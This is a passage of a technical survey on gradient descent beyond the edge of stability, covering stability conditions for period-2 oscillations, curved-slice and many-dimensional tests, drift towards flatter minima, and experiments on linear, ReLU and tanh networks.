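They offer this as an observation with a partial argument, not a theorem. At the minimum where both factors equal the square root of the target, the second-largest Hessian eigenvalue is σ₁² + σ₂², so the bound requires every direction except the leading one to be below its own threshold. In a grid of runs, the boundary between bounded and diverging runs closely followed this bound when ησ₁² was slightly above 1.

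The coupling bound can be stricter than the stability limit from the slice. If the two largest eigenvalues of the target are 1 and 0.9, the slice at the balanced minimum is the same as for two weights at (1, 1), with α = 48, and its orbit would be stable up to η = 1.236. The coupling bound allows only η < 1.053. This limit can't be found from the slice, because the slice doesn't depend on σ₂.

When the bound holds, the one-variable description is accurate. In one run with 8 × 8 matrices, Chen and Bruna started near a minimum with one factor multiplied by 0.8 and the other divided by 0.8, and used a step size 2% above the threshold. The largest singular values of both factors ended up alternating between about 5.3 and 6.1, and the ratio of these two values matches the double well's orbit. In other runs with larger steps, they found period 2 for ησ₁² up to 1.23, period 4 up to 1.28, and mostly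 chaotic behaviour beyond that. The largest singular values of the two factors stayed equal up to 1.38, well into the chaotic range.

### Deeper linear networks

Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*, extend this analysis to a product of L square matrices. They show that the flattest minimum is the balanced one, where every layer has the same singular values, and that its sharpness is

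λ_max = L σ^(2 − 2/L)

where σ is the largest singular value of the target. For σ = 10, that is 20 with two layers, 64.6 with three and 126 with four, so the threshold falls from 0.1 to 0.016. The formula also explains why easy tasks may never reach the edge of stability. In their runs, the sharpness levelled off at this value, and when it was below 2/η the network stayed stable.

At the balanced minimum, the leading eigenvector changes the largest singular value of every layer equally. All entries of the residual matrix then change in proportion, so the single-output formula applies. With m = σ^(1/L), the largest singular value of each layer, it gives

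α = 4L(L − 1)(5L − 4) m^(4L − 6)

With one layer the loss is quadratic and α is zero. With two or more, α is positive.

Balancing also occurs here. The differences between the layers' squared singular values never change under gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Ghosh and colleagues, however, prove that the gap between the last layer and the others keeps shrinking for step sizes between 1 and √2 times the threshold, if the last layer starts at zero and the others start at a small multiple of the identity matrix. The proof guarantees a strict decrease only while the product is below its target, but an oscillating product repeatedly falls below it.

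Their main theorem describes oscillations in several directions at once. In an experiment with three layers and target singular values of 10, 9.5 and 9, the first singular value began to oscillate at a step size of 0.0309, the second at 0.0331 and the third at 0.0356. This seems to contradict the coupling bound, because their list of eigenvalues includes a direction that mixes the first two components, has curvature 62.5 and becomes unstable at a step size of 0.0320, before the second component starts to oscillate.

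The two results differ because gradient descent starts from different points. Ghosh and colleagues assume that the singular vectors stay fixed, so gradient descent never moves in the mixed directions. Chen and Bruna's runs from general starting points diverged when those directions passed their threshold. A sustained oscillation in two or more components may therefore depend on the special starting point that Ghosh and colleagues use.

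Anyone using the theorem to check a simulation should also correct its formula for the orbit. The printed version has an extra factor L. If ρ is a layer's singular value at one end of the orbit, two steps return to it when

ρ^L (1 + k^(2L − 1)) = σ(1 + k^(L − 1)), with k = 1 + η(σ − ρ^L)ρ^(L − 2)

With two layers, σ = 1 and η = 1.01, this gives the double well's values, 0.947 and 1.046, but the printed formula does not.

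### Cross-entropy and other losses

Gan replaces the squared loss by a general function l and studies l(xy). Let z* be a minimum of l, and write α_l for the stability quantity of l itself, treated as a function of one variable. Along the leading eigenvector at a minimum with xy = z*, the product is z* + √s t + z*t²/s. Applying the chain rule gives the stability quantity of the slice:

α = α_l s³ + 24 l'' l''' z* s + 96 (l'')² z*²/s

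For the squared loss ½(z − 1)², the first two terms vanish, which leaves 96/s. The slice test therefore passes, while Gan assigns the squared loss a stability quantity of zero. These results don't conflict, because the two calculations concern different functions. At small step sizes, the minima near the threshold have large s, so the first term dominates and the sign of α_l determines the test result.

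The most useful case is cross-entropy with two classes, or binary cross-entropy. Let q be the target probability, strictly between 0 and 1 so that the minimum is finite, and let p = q(1 − q). At the minimum, the derivatives are

l'' = p, l''' = p(1 − 2q), l'''' = p(1 − 6q + 6q²)

Gan's appendix misprints the last factor in both higher derivatives, as 2 − q and 1 − 6q − 6q² in this notation, but its final result is correct:

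α_l = 2p²(1 − 3p)

This is positive because p is at most ¼. The middle term in the slice formula can be negative, but for cross-entropy the three terms always have a positive sum. The sum can reach zero only if 3(l''')² is at most 2l''l'''', and here 3(l''')² − 2l''l'''' = p², which is positive. The slice test therefore passes at every minimum of this loss with s > 0.

Another slip changes a published value. For the loss (zⁿ − a)², which Gan uses to model deeper networks, the correct result is

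α_l = 16n⁴(n − 1)(5n − 4) z*^(4n − 6)

With n = 2 and a = 1, this is 1,536, which is 16 times the double well's 96, as expected for a loss four times as large. The printed formula gives 1,472. Both expressions are positive for every n ≥ 2, so the conclusion still holds.

The table collects values for testing code. The sign of f''' depends on which way v points in the two-weight and three-weight cases.

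| Loss | Minimum | f'' | f''' | f'''' | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½(tanh x − ½)² | tanh x = ½ | 0.5625 | −1.6875 | 0.5625 | 8.23 |
| ½(x + x³)² | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24 | −24 |
| ½(xy − 1)² | (1, 1) | 2 | 4.243 | 3 | 48 |
| ½(xy − 1)² | (2, ½) | 4.25 | 2.910 | 0.664 | 22.6 |
| ½(xyz − 1)² | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 10.392 | 20 | 264 |
| cross-entropy of z, q = 0.9 | z = 2.197 | 0.09 | −0.072 | 0.0414 | 0.0118 |

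Gan proves that if α_l is positive and the step size is small enough, gradient descent on l(xy) converges even when it starts near a minimum slightly too sharp for the step size. The swings first settle close to the period-2 orbit for the current sharpness. The weights then drift towards flatter minima, and the orbit narrows as the sharpness approaches 2/η. The swings can't shrink quite fast enough to vanish at the threshold itself, so the sharpness overshoots slightly before they die out. The final value is

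λ_max ≈ 2/η − 3(l'')⁴η/α_l

with an error of order η^(5/3). For cross-entropy with q = ½, the correction is 0.375η. At η = 0.1, the predicted final sharpness is 19.96, against a threshold value of 20. For (x²y² − 1)², the correction is 8η, or about 8.3η with the misprinted derivative.

The formula requires the starting sharpness to exceed 2/η by a definite margin. Gan shows a run that started too close to 2/η and did not match the prediction. The formula also fails for the plain squared loss, where α_l is zero. With that loss, if the initial swings are small, the sharpness ends about as far below 2/η as it started above it, as in the example where it went from 4.25 to 4.09.

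### Step sizes near the limit of convergence

These predictions apply only to step sizes slightly above the threshold. Liang and Montúfar, in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, published in 2026, found the largest step size at which gradient descent converges on ½(u·v − c)², where u and v are vectors of weights and c is a target number. For almost every starting point, the limit is the smaller of 1/|c| and

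8 / (S + √(S² − 16c(u·v − c)))

where S is the sum of the squared starting weights. Next to a minimum, u·v is close to c and S is close to the sharpness, so the second expression is about 4/λ_max, twice the usual threshold. Starting next to (2, ½) with c = 1, gradient descent therefore converges for step sizes up to about 0.94, although that minimum becomes unstable at 0.47. Next to (1, 1), the limit is 1, because no flatter minimum exists.

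Near this limit, it becomes hard to predict which minimum gradient descent will reach. For c = 1 and η = 0.8, minima with sharpness between 2 and 2.5 are stable. Liang and Montúfar prove that starting points in an arbitrarily small region on the boundary of convergence can lead to any part of that range. The system also has orbits of every period. Its topological entropy, which measures how fast the number of distinguishable paths grows with their length, is at least log 3. The final sharpness need not be close to 2/η, and large steps don't reliably select the most balanced minimum.

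Without a penalty on the weights, the region of convergence has a smooth boundary, apart from a set of starting points with zero volume. Adding a penalty makes the boundary fractal, so even convergence is unpredictable from starting points near it. In one two-weight example, Liang and Montúfar estimate that the boundary has dimension 1.249, compared with 1 for a smooth curve.

They saw a similar change in a three-layer ReLU network trained on two classes from CIFAR-10. At moderate step sizes, the final sharpness followed a smooth curve close to 2/η. At larger ones, it varied erratically with small changes in the step size and could take almost any value below 2/η.

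## What a straight slice leaves out: the exact condition in many dimensions

A straight slice varies only the coordinate along v and holds the others at their values at the minimum, but gradient descent moves all of them. When the parameters swing along v, the slope of the loss changes in other directions too, so each step also moves the parameters a little sideways. This sideways movement is second order in the size of the swing, but it changes the slope along v at third order, the same order at which α determines whether swings grow or shrink.

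### Mulayoff and Stich's theorem

With the eigenvalues numbered as before and v₁ = v, define

Tᵢ = D³L[v, v, vᵢ] and Q = D⁴L[v, v, v, v]

Here Tᵢ is the third derivative of the loss at the minimum, taken twice along v and once along vᵢ. It is the rate at which the curvature along v changes as the parameters move along vᵢ. Q is the fourth derivative along v. On the slice, T₁ is f''' and Q is f''''.

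Theorem 2 of Mulayoff and Stich, whose paper appeared at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2026, makes three assumptions. The loss has four derivatives at the minimum, the Hessian there is positive definite (every eigenvalue is above zero), and only one eigenvector has the largest eigenvalue. For step sizes slightly above 2/λ₁, a stable period-2 orbit then exists near the minimum if and only if

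3(T₁²/λ₁ + T₂²/λ₂ + … + T_d²/λ_d) > Q

If the inequality is reversed, gradient descent leaves the immediate neighbourhood of the minimum at any step size above the threshold. The case of equality needs separate treatment, even though the condition is stated as "if and only if". For example, both sides are zero for ½x² − x⁶, yet gradient descent has a stable orbit when η is just above 2.

Multiplying the condition by λ₁ shows how it relates to the slice test:

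α_full = α + 3λ₁(T₂²/λ₂ + … + T_d²/λ_d) > 0

The slice gives only the first term of α_full, which is α. Each of the other terms is a square divided by a positive eigenvalue, so the other directions can only raise α_full. A minimum that passes the slice test therefore has a stable orbit, while one that fails has a stable orbit only if the missing terms outweigh the negative α.

Chen and Bruna suggested that in many dimensions a positive α along the leading eigenvector was necessary for stable oscillation, and left open whether it was sufficient. Mulayoff and Stich showed that it is sufficient but not necessary. A positive α is therefore stronger evidence of stable oscillation than Chen and Bruna could claim, but a negative α does not rule it out.

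### A stable minimum that fails the slice test

Their counterexample has two parameters:

L(x₁, x₂) = ½x₁² + x₂²/10 + βx₁²x₂ + x₁⁴/10

At the origin the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.2, the leading eigenvector lies along the x₁ axis, and the threshold is η = 2. On the slice x₂ = 0 the term with β vanishes, which leaves ½x₁² + x₁⁴/10. The slice therefore gives α = −2.4 for every β. The missing derivative is T₂ = 2β, so

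α_full = −2.4 + 3 × (2β)²/0.2 = 60β² − 2.4

This is positive when |β| is above 0.2. Mulayoff and Stich ran gradient descent for a range of β and found that it diverged when |β| was below 0.2 and produced period-2 orbits when |β| was above 0.2.

The update for x₂ explains the result. With η = 2 it is

x₂ → 0.6x₂ − 2βx₁²

Near the threshold each step turns x₁ into roughly −x₁, so x₁² hardly changes and the second term acts as a constant push. Under a constant push, x₂ settles where 0.4x₂ = −2βx₁², which is x₂ = −5βx₁². Substituting this into the loss gives

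½x₁² + (0.1 − 2.5β²)x₁⁴

The quartic coefficient is negative when |β| exceeds 0.2. The valley that gradient descent follows then flattens with distance, like f₋, even though the straight slice steepens, like f₊.

By symmetry the orbit has an exact formula. It alternates between x₁ = a and x₁ = −a while x₂ stays at −5βa², with

a² = (η − 2) / (η(10β² − 0.4))

These values at η = 2.1 are useful for testing code:

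| β | Slice α | α_full | Quartic coefficient after x₂ settles | Orbit: x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.4 | −1.8 | 0.075 | none |
| 0.3 | −2.4 | 3.0 | −0.125 | ±0.309 and −0.143 |
| 0.5 | −2.4 | 12.6 | −0.525 | ±0.151 and −0.057 |

The condition is still local. For β = 0.5, the loss has saddles at x₁ = ±0.69, x₂ = −1.19, and it falls without limit along the curve beyond them.

### The curved slice

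The same substitution works for any loss that satisfies the theorem's assumptions. Let F(t) be the lowest loss near the minimum among points whose coordinate along v is t. In other words, fix the displacement along v and minimise over all the other coordinates. Write wᵢ for the displacement along vᵢ. To the order that matters, the terms containing wᵢ are

½λᵢwᵢ² + ½Tᵢt²wᵢ

They are smallest at wᵢ = −Tᵢt²/(2λᵢ), where they add up to −Tᵢ²t⁴/(8λᵢ). The points (t, w₂, …, w_d) trace a curve that leaves the minimum along v and then bends away from it. The derivatives of the loss on this curved slice, at t = 0, are

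F'' = λ₁, F''' = T₁, F'''' = Q − 3(T₂²/λ₂ + … + T_d²/λ_d)

Putting the derivatives along the curved slice into the one-variable formula 3(F''')² − F''F'''' gives α_full. The exact condition is therefore the ordinary slice test applied to a curved slice instead of a straight one.

This also explains why the extra terms never lower α. Letting the other coordinates adjust can only lower the loss, so the curved slice lies on or below the straight one. The two slices have the same second and third derivatives at the minimum, so the curved slice's fourth derivative there must be equal or smaller, and a smaller fourth derivative raises α.

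As in the example, gradient descent follows the curve because t² is almost constant from step to step, so wᵢ settles where the loss has no slope along vᵢ. This condition defines the minimised loss. The formula for the orbit's width also applies, with α_full in place of α. For β = 0.5 and η = 2.1, it gives a half-width of 0.154, compared with the exact value of 0.151.

On a curved slice, the horizontal axis must be the coordinate along v, not the distance along the curve. For β = 0.1, the correct fourth derivative is 1.8, which predicts instability. The curve is longer than its projection onto v, so using distance along the curve changes the fourth derivative to −2.2, and the test would wrongly predict a stable orbit.

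In a network with many outputs, the residuals form a vector r. With a squared loss and a perfect fit, the part of r'' perpendicular to r' counts against stability on the straight slice. On the curved slice, other parameters can often cancel that part. For example, the earlier model with residuals t + ½ct² and ½t² fails the slice test at c = 0.3, where α = −0.84. Adding a second parameter y that changes the second residual to ½t² + ½y leaves the straight slice at y = 0 unchanged. But y can now settle at −t², which makes the second residual zero and reduces the loss to ½(t + ½ct²)². For this loss α_full is 24c², or 2.16 at c = 0.3, so gradient descent has a stable orbit.

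An overparameterised network, which has more parameters than it needs to fit its data, can usually adjust each output separately in this way, at least for small changes. The cancellation is complete in the example because y enters the outputs linearly and does not interact with t. In a real network the parameters interact, which can raise or lower α_full. Even so, a negative α for a network with thousands of outputs is weak evidence of instability.

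### How the proof works

Mulayoff and Stich treat gradient descent as a map ψ(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ) and apply the standard theory of flip bifurcations. At η = 2/λ₁, the multiplier along v is −1, and the multiplier along each other eigenvector vᵢ is 1 − 2λᵢ/λ₁. Under the two assumptions on the Hessian, these other multipliers all lie strictly between −1 and 1, so displacements in the other directions shrink until the iterates lie close to a curve tangent to v, called the centre manifold. To second order, it is the curve on which the other coordinates no longer change from one step to the next.

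Along this curve, the sign of the first Lyapunov coefficient C₀ again determines stability. Its textbook formula in many dimensions is

C₀ = (1/6) v·D³ψ[v, v, v] − ½ v·D²ψ[v, p], with p = (Dψ − I)⁻¹ D²ψ[v, v]

For gradient descent, Dψ − I is −ηH, the second derivative of ψ is −η times the third derivative of L, and the third derivative of ψ is −η times the fourth. The vector p then becomes H⁻¹D³L[v, v], and

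C₀ = (η/6)(3 Σᵢ Tᵢ²/λᵢ − Q)

At the threshold this equals α_full/(3λ₁²), which reduces to the earlier one-variable expression when there are no other directions. The proof needs a positive definite Hessian for the matrix inverse in p.

### Flat directions

The Hessian is rarely positive definite at the minima of overparameterised networks, because these minima form connected sets with flat directions along them. The exact condition then contains a division by zero. The dynamics also change, because displacements along flat directions never shrink. Mulayoff and Stich list this as a limit of their theorem, but note that a penalty on the weights often makes the Hessian positive definite.

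Gan, in the bifurcation paper of June 2026, replaces the inverse of the Hessian with its pseudoinverse. The pseudoinverse inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and maps flat directions to zero, so the sum runs only over the directions in which the loss curves. The analysis assumes a single leading eigenvector and no flat directions apart from those that run along the set of minima. It then splits the motion in two. Across the set, a positive coefficient gives a stable period-2 orbit. Along the set, two steps of gradient descent move the parameters by approximately

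−ηp² ∇λ_max

where p is now the displacement along v, a number, and the gradient includes only directions along the set. The iterates therefore drift towards flatter minima while they oscillate, and they drift faster when the swings are wider.

This formula agrees with the earlier rule for the imbalance between the weights in a check near the two-weight minimum (2, ½). With η = 0.48 and a displacement of 0.03 along v, both give a drop in sharpness of about 0.006 over two steps. The drift in Gan's appendix is half the correct value because the derivation treats the linear part of the update as zero along the set of minima, where it is actually the identity. The lemma in Gan's main text has the right factor.

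With drift, gradient descent can converge instead of oscillating forever. In Gan's Theorem 4.4, the step size is exactly 2/λ_max, with λ_max evaluated at some minimum θ*. If the coefficient is positive there and the sharpness has a non-zero slope along the set of minima, gradient descent from any point close enough to θ* converges to a minimum in the set. Some of the nearby minima are too sharp for the step size, and runs that start beside them drift to flatter ones.

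Two formulas in the June paper need correcting. The one-variable condition is printed as 3f'''/f'' − f'''' but should be 3(f''')²/f'' − f''''. The printed version cannot be right, because reversing the axis changes the sign of f''' but not the behaviour of gradient descent. For two-class cross-entropy with target probability 0.9, the printed expression gives −2.44, while the correct one gives 0.13.

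The other slip is in Lemma 5.2, on losses of the form l(xy). With s = x² + y², the coefficient should be

C₀ = (η/6)[(3(l''')²/l'' − l'''')s² + 24 l'''xy + 96 l''x²y²/s²]

In the printed lemma, the last denominator is s instead of s², and l''' is missing its square. For the squared loss ½(xy − 1)² at (2, ½), the bracket should be 5.3, but the printed formula gives 22.6. The appendix has the right denominator but drops a factor of 12 from the last term of the fourth derivative, which must be restored to get 96. The corrected formula agrees with the slice formula derived earlier, as it must, because the Hessian of a loss of this form has only one non-zero eigenvalue at a minimum.

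### When the sign of the coefficient is not enough

With flat directions, a negative coefficient does not imply that gradient descent escapes. Consider

L(x, y) = ½(1 + y)x² + x⁴/10

The minima lie on the line x = 0 with y above −1, and each has sharpness 1 + y. At the origin, the pseudoinverse gives α_full = −2.4, the same value as the straight slice. With η = 2 and a start at x = 0.01, y = 0.05, where the nearest minimum has sharpness 1.05, the swings in x grow to about 0.077 in 28 steps. Each step also lowers y by x², which eventually makes the valley flat enough for the swings to shrink, and the run converges to a minimum with sharpness of about 0.94.

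Adding a weak penalty of 0.005y² makes the origin an isolated minimum with a second eigenvalue of 0.01. This adds the term 3 × 1²/0.01 = 300 to the exact condition, which raises α_full from −2.4 to 297.6. The pseudoinverse had left out the direction that stabilizes the oscillation. Where the sharpness varies along the set of minima, a positive coefficient is therefore sufficient in Gan's theorem, but a negative one is inconclusive, as is a failed slice test.

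At the edge of stability, something also pushes the parameters towards sharper regions. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, models this with a loss g + εh, where g has a valley of minima and the small term εh moves the parameters along it. The model has three timescales. The parameters jump along v at every step, the sharpness rises and falls over about 1/√ε steps, and the parameters move along the valley over about 1/ε steps. Once the sharpness reaches 2/η, the oscillation grows just wide enough for its drift towards flatter minima to cancel the push towards sharper ones. On the slowest timescale, the parameters descend h along the valley, with the sharpness kept at or below 2/η. Cohen, Damian and colleagues had found empirically that this "central flow" tracks averaged training paths well. Berthier's derivation matches terms order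 by order without bounding the error, so its results are not theorems.

Berthier's smallest example shows how α enters. It has

g = ½(y + ζx)x² and h = −x − y

so the sharpness in the valley is y, and the slice along x has f''' = 3ζ and f'''' = 0. That gives α = 27ζ². With ζ = 1 and η = 0.3, the sharpness rises to 2/η = 6.67, fluctuates around it and settles. Berthier attributes this damping to the cubic term. A linear calculation around the period-2 orbit, for small ε, puts the boundary at ζ² = 2/9, where α = 6. Below that value the fluctuations slowly grow, even though α is positive. The reason is that each step uses the sharpness from before the drift, and this delay amplifies the fluctuations unless α is large enough to overcome it. With several eigenvalues at the threshold, Berthier finds that the fluctuations persist.

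### Convergence near the flattest minima

Stronger theorems hold close to the flattest minima in the set. *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (MacDonald, Min and colleagues, 2025) studies squared losses with a single output and a single training example. The Hessian then has one non-zero eigenvalue at each minimum, so no other direction is curved. The paper's condition at the threshold is that α/(3λ²) is positive, which is exactly the slice test.

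MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold*, extended the theory to any number of outputs and examples, and repaired a flawed step in the earlier proof. At the threshold their coefficient is one third of 3ΣTᵢ²/λᵢ − Q, with the sum over non-zero eigenvalues, so it has the same sign as Gan's. They show that gradient descent near the flattest minima behaves in three ways, depending on the sharpness λ_F of those minima:

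- If η is below 2/λ_F, the iterates may first move away from the set of minima, but they drift until the sharpness falls below 2/η and then converge exponentially fast. They usually stop before reaching the flattest minima.
- If η equals 2/λ_F, they converge to one of the flattest minima, at a rate proportional to 1/√t after t steps.
- If η is slightly above 2/λ_F, they converge to a period-2 orbit around one of the flattest minima, with a width proportional to √(ηλ_F − 2).

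The two-weight network showed the first case when it started near (2, ½), and the last when η was slightly above 1.

Besides a positive coefficient, the theorems require the outputs to respond independently to small parameter changes at every minimum. The sharpness must rise quadratically as the parameters move along the set of minima away from the flattest ones, where the coefficient must have zero gradient. Gradient descent started on a short segment along v must also stay on that segment. MacDonald and Vidal prove that products of matrices meet all these conditions if the hidden layers are wide enough and the target has full rank and a single largest singular value. For two 2 × 2 matrices, which have eight parameters, the minima form a four-dimensional set, and the flattest ones form a two-dimensional subset of it. Runs with three 2 × 2 matrices, five for each case, matched the predicted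 behaviour.

No one has shown that an ordinary nonlinear network satisfies these conditions. MacDonald and Vidal also say that their results cover only the final stage of edge-of-stability training, after gradient descent has reached the neighbourhood of the flattest minima.

### Computing the extra terms

The sum over eigenvectors looks impossible to compute for a network with millions of them, but it requires only one linear system. The vector u = D³L[v, v, ·] has components Tᵢ in the eigenvector basis, so the whole sum ΣTᵢ²/λᵢ equals u·H⁻¹u. Starting from the λ, v and α of the slice test:

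```
u ← gradient of vᵀH(θ)v with respect to θ, holding v fixed
T1 ← u · v
b ← u − T1 v                      (remove the part the slice already has)
solve H q = b by conjugate gradients, starting from q = 0
α_full ← α + 3 λ (b · q)
```

Conjugate gradients solves a linear system iteratively, using only products of the matrix with vectors, so the Hessian-vector products from the slice test are enough. In the two-parameter example with β = 0.5, u is (0, 1), q is (0, 5) and b·q is 5. This adds 15 to the slice's −2.4, giving 12.6.

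For a positive definite Hessian, the estimate b·q rises towards its final value, apart from rounding errors. If α_full becomes positive after ten iterations, the minimum has passed the test and the calculation can stop. If α_full is negative, the result is inconclusive until the method has converged.

When the Hessian has flat directions, b usually has a component along them, because the sharpness changes along the set of minima. Then no q satisfies Hq = b, and ordinary conjugate gradients can diverge. Gan's code from April 2026, written for measurements on a small image classifier, uses a least-squares variant called CGLS, which approaches the pseudoinverse solution. CGLS converges more slowly because it in effect works with H². If the largest eigenvalue is 1,000 times the smallest non-zero one, the standard bounds on the number of iterations needed to reduce the error a thousandfold are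 about 120 for ordinary conjugate gradients and about 3,800 for CGLS. Gan's code runs at most 50. Clustered eigenvalues speed up both methods, but 50 iterations may still miss much of the contribution from weakly curved directions.

Tiny eigenvalues are the harder problem, because the formula divides by them. Suppose the sharpness is 100 and a direction with eigenvalue 0.0001 has a true Tᵢ of zero. An error of 0.001 in Tᵢ adds

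3 × 100 × 0.001²/0.0001 = 3

to α_full, and a thousand such directions would add 3,000. As long as the eigenvalues are positive, these errors always push the result towards stability. Rounding can also turn a zero eigenvalue into a tiny positive one, and the pseudoinverse then gives a direction enormous weight that it should have ignored. At a point in the middle of training, some eigenvalues may be negative. Their terms count against stability, and a positive slice α no longer guarantees a positive α_full.

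Near the threshold, the coordinate along vᵢ takes about λ₁/(2λᵢ) steps to settle onto the curved slice. For a run of N steps at a roughly constant step size, a sensible cutoff is therefore to drop eigenvalues below about λ₁/(2N), which keeps the directions that have time to respond. The direction above needs about 500,000 steps, so in a run of 1,000 it would hardly move towards its settled position, and its term has little bearing on that run. The dropped directions behave like flat ones, and drift describes them better. Repeating the calculation with several cutoffs shows how far a positive α_full depends on eigenvalues too small to trust.

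## What the test has shown on trained networks

Only two published experiments appear to have evaluated the condition while a nonlinear network was training. Chen and Bruna measured α on small networks learning to classify handwritten digits, and Gan measured the many-dimensional quantity on a larger network learning to classify photographs. Both found positive values at the edge of stability, but neither measured exactly the quantity the slice test requires.

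### Small networks on handwritten digits

Chen and Bruna trained fully connected ReLU networks with three, four and five layers, and 16 neurons in each layer, on 2,000 images of handwritten zeros and ones from MNIST. They kept only the 79 of each image's 784 pixels that varied most across the dataset. They minimised the squared loss by full-batch gradient descent with step sizes of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.35, all large enough to reach the edge of stability. For comparison, they also trained a three-layer network with a step size of 0.1.

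The experiments tested whether the gradient points along the leading eigenvector while the network oscillates, and whether α is positive in the direction of the oscillation. In the three-layer run at η = 0.5, gradient descent was beyond the edge of stability during epochs 10–14 and 21–60, a total of 45 updates, since each epoch of full-batch gradient descent is a single step. In those epochs, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the leading eigenvector was close to 1. At the line-search minima, α was positive except for a few slightly negative values outside those epochs. The four- and five-layer networks behaved the same way.

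The slice in this experiment followed the gradient rather than the leading eigenvector. The justification was that the two slices are the same if the directions coincide. The cosine of the angle between them is a weak check on this, because it barely changes at small angles. A cosine of 0.98 corresponds to an angle of 11.5 degrees, and in the earlier two-parameter example an error of about 12 degrees was enough to reverse the sign of α.

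Whenever a network swings along v, its gradient should show some alignment with v, because the gradient along each eigenvector is roughly the displacement times the eigenvalue. With a sharpness of 4, a displacement of 0.1 along v gives a gradient component of 0.4. If the rest of the gradient has length 0.05, the cosine between the gradient and v is 0.992. The alignment can disappear when the swings are small. In their discussion of matrix factorisation, Chen and Bruna warn that the gradient near a minimum need not line up with the leading eigenvector.

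The positive values from the digit networks were still informative, because a stable oscillation can give a negative α when measured this way. In Mulayoff and Stich's two-parameter example with β = 0.5 and η = 2.1, gradient descent alternates between x₁ = 0.151 and x₁ = −0.151 while x₂ stays at −0.057. The gradient at both points lies along x₁, so a line search from either point moves towards the other and stops halfway. There, the derivatives along the line are f'' = 0.943, f''' = 0 and f'''' = 2.4, which give α = −2.26.

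The choice of task may partly explain why. Models with many unrelated outputs fail the slice test much more easily, but zeros and ones are easy to separate, and a network that separates them may change most of its outputs together. It would then behave much like a model with a single output, for which multiplying weights makes α positive. Ten classes would be a harder test. A smooth activation function would also be a harder test, because derivatives at a single point of a ReLU network can fail to reflect the kinks that each swing crosses.

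### A student network that starts at a sharp minimum

In another experiment, Chen and Bruna tested which minimum a network ends up near when the step size is large. A fixed "teacher" network produced the targets, and a "student" network of the same shape was trained to reproduce them. The teacher sums the outputs of 16 ReLU units, each of which takes one of the 16 inputs. In the student, unit i has a vector of input weights wᵢ and an output weight vᵢ. Multiplying wᵢ by a positive number k and dividing vᵢ by k leaves the function unchanged, so many students match the teacher exactly but differ in sharpness.

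The student started close to a sharp minimum, with the ratio ‖wᵢ‖/vᵢ ranging from 1 in the first unit to about 3.75 in the last. It trained for 100 epochs on 10,000 points drawn from the unit sphere. With a step size of η = 0.5, each unit kept its initial ratio. With η = 2.6, all the ratios converged to about 1.21 and the student continued to oscillate. Chen and Bruna then cut η to 0.5 for another 20 epochs, and the student converged to a much flatter minimum than in the run that had used 0.5 from the start.

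They calculated that the minimum is flattest at a ratio of 1.21, with a stability threshold of about η = 2.5. For inputs spread evenly over the sphere and the same ratio in every unit, an exact calculation also gives the lowest sharpness near 1.21, where the sharpness is 0.801 and the threshold is 2.50. For a single unit, the best ratio is 1. With 16 units, the leading eigenvector also turns each unit's input weights towards the other inputs. This adds curvature, which a smaller output weight reduces.

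The step size of 2.6 was therefore about 4% too large even for the flattest of these minima. Like the two-weight network above η = 1, the student moved to the flattest minima and oscillated around them. This supports the theory of drift but does not test the slice condition, because Chen and Bruna did not compute α in this run. With unlimited data, α would not exist at these minima, because turning a ReLU unit's input weights by a small angle φ adds a term proportional to −|φ|³ to the loss, and this term has no fourth derivative at φ = 0. The term flattens the valley away from the minimum, so it favours a stable oscillation.

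### A tanh network on photographs

Gan trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. The step sizes were 0.05 and 0.02, which set the sharpness threshold at 40 and 100. In both runs the sharpness rose to the threshold and oscillated around it, while the loss kept falling over long stretches. The measured stability quantity was large and positive during this phase.

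The caption of Gan's plot describes the quantity as calculated from derivatives along the sharpest direction, which sounds like the slice α. The definition and the code show that it is the many-dimensional quantity

P = 3(T₁²/λ₁ + T₂²/λ₂ + …) − Q = α_full/λ₁

with a pseudoinverse to deal with flat directions. A positive P means that the exact condition holds, provided that its other assumptions do. It leaves the sign of the slice α open, because the terms for the other eigenvectors may have outweighed a negative α. Calculating P already requires the vector D³L[v, v, ·] and the fourth derivative Q. One more inner product, of that vector with v, would have given the slice α at every point of the same plot.

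A "large" value of P is hard to interpret because weakly curved directions can dominate the sum. The network has about 655,000 parameters, so if it fitted 5,000 images perfectly under a squared loss, with at most two outputs per image, at least 98% of its Hessian eigenvalues would be zero. The result can therefore depend heavily on how the code treats very small eigenvalues.

The predicted width of the oscillation would be easier to interpret. The half-width is √(3λ₁δ/P), where δ = ηλ₁ − 2. For example, with a sharpness λ₁ of 40, δ = 0.05 and P = 6,000, the parameters should swing about 0.03 to either side. Comparing this number with the actual swings would test the theory much more severely than checking the sign of P.

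The code evaluates P at the network's current weights, which lie on the side of the valley during an oscillation. This tends to raise the value, as it did on f₊. On the quartic f₋ at η = 2.1, the formula for α gives 10.3 at the two points of the orbit and 6 at the minimum. Chen and Bruna's line search avoids most of this error, so they measure at a better point in the valley, but Gan's measurement uses the right direction and includes the terms that a straight slice leaves out.

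In April 2026, Gan concluded cautiously that the positive values "can help indicate why training remains stable" and that whether complex networks satisfy conditions of this kind "remains a question". In the bifurcation paper published in June, Gan cites the same experiment as having already shown that fully connected networks satisfy the condition at their minima. The experiment consisted of two runs with one architecture, measured away from any minimum, so it cannot support that claim. Gan also acknowledges in the June paper that no theory explains from first principles why the coefficient should be positive in practical models.

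### Transformers and other larger models

No published work appears to have computed α or α_full on a transformer, a convolutional network or any language model. Mulayoff and Stich illustrate their gradient descent theorem with functions of one and two variables. Ghosh and colleagues apply the slice condition along several Hessian eigenvectors, but as a step in a proof about deep linear networks. Other recent papers measure some of the quantities needed to compute α and α_full.

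Litman tested the predicted orbit width on a two-layer linear network with ten inputs, three hidden units and five outputs. The distance between the orbit's two points grew continuously from zero, in proportion to the square root of the excess step size, as predicted. Litman also trained a three-layer network on CIFAR-10 with GELU, a smooth activation similar to ReLU, but used it only to measure curvature along the steps. That curvature levelled off near 2/η. Litman notes that gradient descent on real networks nearly returns to the same point after two steps but does not settle into an exact period-2 orbit.

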